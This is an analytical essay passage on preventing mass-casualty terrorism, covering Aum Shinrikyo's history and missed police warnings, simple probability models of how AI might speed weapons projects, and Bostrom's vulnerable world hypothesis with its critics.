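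Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has forbidden police to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of his personality and characteristics. They may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, including to prevent a terrorist attack when the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Even with these limits, face recognition can misidentify people. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours because software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter. The match was only a possible identification, and the officers could have checked where he was on the day of the theft before arresting him.

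## Would a group be stopped before it did great harm?

The Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on too little evidence, whereas the Japanese police waited too long to act against the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo. A police laboratory found traces of the nerve agent sarin near one of Aum's compounds in November 1994, but the police planned their raid for 22 March 1995. Aum attacked the Tokyo subway two days before that date. Studies of how groups end examine whether a group stopped and what stopped it, but when a group might kill thousands of people at once, it matters more whether it stops before that attack.

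### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 by 1995. Jones and Libicki report that it had at least 30,000 followers in Russia. It recruited many scientists and engineers, and the men who attacked the Tokyo subway included a former heart surgeon. It had millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Because it was a registered religion, it paid no tax on its religious income and the police were wary of investigating it.

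Aum's violence grew gradually. A follower drowned during a ritual in 1988, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Early the next year members killed the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle committed the crimes themselves, which made it hard for any of them to back out. Asahara had taught that his followers would survive the end of the world. He set out to bring it about after Aum spent millions on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won very few votes.

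Much of what outsiders know about the weapons programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with imprisoned members, some of them on death row. Between 1990 and 1993 Aum repeatedly sprayed what it hoped were biological weapons near targets such as the parliament and Narita airport. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Bleek blames Aum's bungling for the failures as much as the difficulty of the task. Asahara decided instead that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

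Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140, according to *Other Violent Incidents*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice. In December it used another nerve agent to murder a man Asahara believed was a spy.

### What the police knew

The police had several chances to discover the programmes or act against them.

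| Date | Warning or missed chance |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1990 | Police arrested three leaders for fraud over land on which Aum was secretly building a weapons plant |
| 1993 | Neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building; police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack |
| July 1994 | Police traced purchases of ingredients for sarin to an Aum front company |
| August 1994 | Police learned that the Matsumoto casualties included a judge who was hearing a case about Aum |
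| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory found sarin residue in soil from near an Aum compound |
| 1 January 1995 | A national newspaper reported the residue on its front page |

The July and January entries come from FCCJ, the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. The 1990 arrests led Aum's leaders to expect a raid, so they dismantled their weapons facilities and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. Officers investigating a land deal had apparently delayed the programme by more than a year without knowing it existed.

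When Takashi Kakimi took over the National Police Agency's criminal bureau in September 1993, the police did not consider Aum dangerous, he told The Japan Times (2025), although the group had already murdered at least four people. "We were completely behind," he said. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's 2025 book about the case, describes what went wrong. After the Matsumoto attack, the local police fixed on an innocent resident as their suspect. Once the laboratory had found sarin, senior officers worried that a raid on the plant would endanger their men. They wanted to send elite investigators from the Tokyo force, but that force had no jurisdiction because Aum was not known to have committed a crime in Tokyo. They also needed protective clothing from the military.

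The police gained a legal basis for a raid in February 1995, when Aum kidnapped a man in Tokyo whose sister had fled the group. He died in its custody. The police then set the raid for 22 March. Six officers in the Tokyo force were Aum followers, so someone may have warned the leaders. The subway attack, which Aum apparently meant as a diversion, killed 14 people and injured more than 5,800.

### A success for policing that came too late

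More than 2,000 officers joined the investigation that followed. They raided 25 sites on 22 March, found Asahara on 16 May and had arrested more than 400 members by mid-1996, mostly on charges such as kidnapping and drug offences. Courts removed the group's religious status and declared it bankrupt. Followers left cyanide devices at Tokyo stations in May and July 1995, but Aum never carried out another deadly attack. Japan's Ministry of Justice considers Aum's successor groups dangerous. They still had about 1,600 members in January 2025, according to the ministry's annual review, *内外情勢の回顧と展望*.

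Jones and Libicki studied which methods end groups, so they are right to count Aum as a success for policing, because arrests ended its violence. But the police let the group operate for six years after its first murder, then took only eight weeks to go from the first raids to Asahara's arrest. If they had made the same arrests in December 1994, before the subway attack, the RAND totals would count Aum the same way, and the passengers would have been unharmed.

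Ordering the raid was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. A raid in December could also have provoked an attack if the leaders had heard about it. Any group with a weapon ready poses that danger, which is a reason to act before the weapon exists, even though the evidence is usually weaker then.

A few people using AI would avoid several of the mistakes that exposed Aum. They would not need a compound, and with no followers trying to leave, they would have no reason to murder defectors or kidnap their relatives. They would still have to buy materials, and their laboratory would produce waste and smells. They would also lack Aum's money and trained staff, and even with those Aum failed to make a working biological weapon.

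### How shorter projects change the odds

A simple model shows how much speed might matter. Suppose every group faces a constant hazard rate *h* of ending, whether through police action, a quarrel or loss of interest. The chance that it lasts *T* years is then exp(−*hT*). The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much AI would shorten a project of this kind.

If half of groups end within five years, the hazard rate *h* is about 0.14 a year, and 57 per cent of groups will last long enough to finish a four-year project. If AI cuts the project to one year, 87 per cent will. Since this share depends only on *h* multiplied by the project's length *T*, bringing it back to 57 per cent would require a hazard rate four times as high. About 43 per cent of groups would then have to end each year, up from 13 per cent.

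Policing would have to become more than four times as effective, because the police can't make members quarrel or lose interest four times as often. If policing accounted for half the original hazard rate and the other causes stayed the same, it would have to become seven times as effective.

However, the assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. In the lists that Phillips compared, about half of groups on average did not survive their first year. A one-year project still has to get through that dangerous first year, so speed helps less than a constant rate would imply. For a secret project, the risk could instead rise each year as evidence builds up and the police get closer, and speed would then help more.

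| Assumption | Groups that last four years | Groups that last one year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, with half ending within five years | 57% | 87% |
| Half end in the first year, then a tenth of the rest each year | 36% | 50% |
| Rate rises steadily from zero, with half ending within five years | 64% | 97% |

Speed improves a group's chances in every row, but by very different amounts. Choosing well between the rows would require data on groups that attempted something similar, and few groups ever have.

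Calendar time may also be the wrong measure, because some risks of detection depend on what a group does rather than how long it takes. If a project requires five suspicious purchases and each has a 10 per cent chance of alerting somebody, 59 per cent of groups will make all five without alerting anybody, whether they spread the purchases over four years or one. Rushing could raise the risk, since a supplier is more likely to notice five orders in a month than five in three years. AI would shorten the time in which a member might talk, but it would not make the purchases less suspicious.

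Finally, most projects would fail even if nobody interfered. Suppose only 2 per cent of the groups that lasted long enough ended up with a weapon that worked. Cutting the project from four years to one would raise the overall chance of success from 1.1 to 1.7 per cent. If AI also raised the 2 per cent success rate to 10 per cent, the overall chance would be nearly 9 per cent. On these numbers, help with avoiding mistakes matters much more than speed. Fewer mistakes would also mean fewer warnings for the authorities. As Bleek points out, Aum's failed attacks were a sign of what it would try next, although the police missed it.

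### Fifty attempts

Even a high chance of stopping each group may not be enough if there are many of them. Suppose 50 groups attempt a catastrophic attack over some period, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being stopped, whether by the police, its own mistakes or a change of heart. The chance that all 50 are stopped is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. On average, two or three would succeed. For a 90 per cent chance that all 50 are stopped, each would need a 99.8 per cent chance of being stopped.

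Reducing the number of attempts helps about as much as stopping a larger share of them. If there are five attempts instead of 50, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping them all is 77 per cent. Keeping 50 attempts but raising the chance of stopping each one to 99.5 per cent gives almost the same result. A programme that persuades people to give up early may therefore help as much as better detection, even if it never uncovers a plot.

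This arithmetic treats the attempts as independent, but they would not be. Governments learn from each attack. Japan made it illegal to possess sarin and gave its police wider powers after 1995, so a second Aum would have faced a harder task. Several groups could also exploit the same weakness in the defences, such as a supplier that never checked its customers. In the extreme case, where the defences stop either every group or none, there would be a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 50 and a 5 per cent chance that all 50 would get through.

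Successful attacks also vary widely in how much harm they do. Aum released a nerve agent in one of the world's busiest subways at rush hour, and nearly everyone exposed survived. Even when nobody prevents an attack, quick medical treatment can keep it from becoming a catastrophe, as can protective equipment if the weapon is a disease.

### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, he asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Only a few people would have built one,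 but no police force could have watched everyone who owned the materials.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. At present, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

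Bostrom considers slowing dangerous research and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough alone. Changing motives would have to work on nearly everyone, because stopping 95 per cent of 50 attempts would still let two or three through. That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. To show what policing might require, he imagines a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He does not propose building this system now, and he accepts that a tyrant could misuse it.

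Some critics consider that misuse the greater danger. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, because it would have no foreign rivals and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. A state strong enough to stop every attacker could also stop anyone who tried to reform it. Bostrom can reply that a free society also loses its freedom if it lets a few people destroy it. Which danger is greater depends on how likely each is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

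The physicist David Deutsch offers a different reason for optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that open societies create knowledge faster than their enemies do, and that slowing progress would also slow the search for defences. In Bostrom's metaphor, a white ball can cancel out a black one, as when a vaccine protects people from a disease. Deutsch's argument is persuasive about what happens over decades, but a new weapon may spread before anyone has a defence against it.

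Bostrom's example also leaves out the obstacle that has mattered most in practice, which is that real nuclear weapons need material few states can make. Governments can guard that material and leave everyone else alone. When a weapon depends on something scarce, controlling the suppliers achieves much of what he imagines universal surveillance doing. His hypothesis is about technologies with no such obstacle. It includes no prediction of when one will appear and no claim that AI will produce it, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence against it.

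### How many people want to kill on this scale?

The number of attempts depends on how many people both want to kill thousands and are able to. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the subway attack, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. They were wrong, and no terrorist has yet killed a thousand people with such a weapon.

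That record is only partly encouraging. If the chance of such an attack had been 10 per cent a year, there would have been only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing none in the 31 years since 1995, so a risk that high is unlikely. But a risk of 2 per cent a year is consistent with the record, because it would have given a 53 per cent chance of seeing none. If the risk stayed at that level, there would be a 47 per cent chance of at least one attack in the next 31 years.

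CSIS attributes the record partly to a lack of interest. Most militant groups want a political result, and the effects of a large biological attack are hard to predict. Aum is the main exception, and the nihilists described earlier may be another. Japan Today's *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* reports European concern about violence driven mostly by young people online. Few teenagers who want to cause as much death as possible have the patience or training for a long project.

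But people with the training seldom want to use it this way. The FBI concluded that a US Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before a trial could test the evidence. If the FBI was right, he had skills Aum never acquired. But some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as he could.

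Some invented numbers illustrate the overlap between the two groups. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on this scale, which would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If one in 10,000 of them had the necessary ability, about one person would have both the motive and the ability. If AI gave the ability to one in 100, about 80 people would have both, without any change in their motives.

The physician John Sotos made a similar calculation for the whole of civilisation in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019). In his model, a civilisation's expected lifespan depends on how many people could destroy it and how likely each is to try. Using data on biomedical publications, he estimated that ours would probably survive for decades to centuries. This estimate is too pessimistic if, as seems likely, most people who publish biomedical research could not make a weapon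 that could end civilisation. The model is more useful for showing that the number of capable people matters as much as their intentions.

Airline pilots are a rough comparison, since hundreds of thousands of people have had the power to kill everyone on board a plane. Almost none have used it, but investigators found that the co-pilot Andreas Lubitz deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators reached a similar conclusion about the captain of a Mozambican airliner that crashed in Namibia in 2013. These men may have wanted to die more than they wanted to kill, so they are a poor guide to how many people seek mass murder. But they had completed years of training and passed medical checks, and someone who gets his skills from AI would not have to do either.
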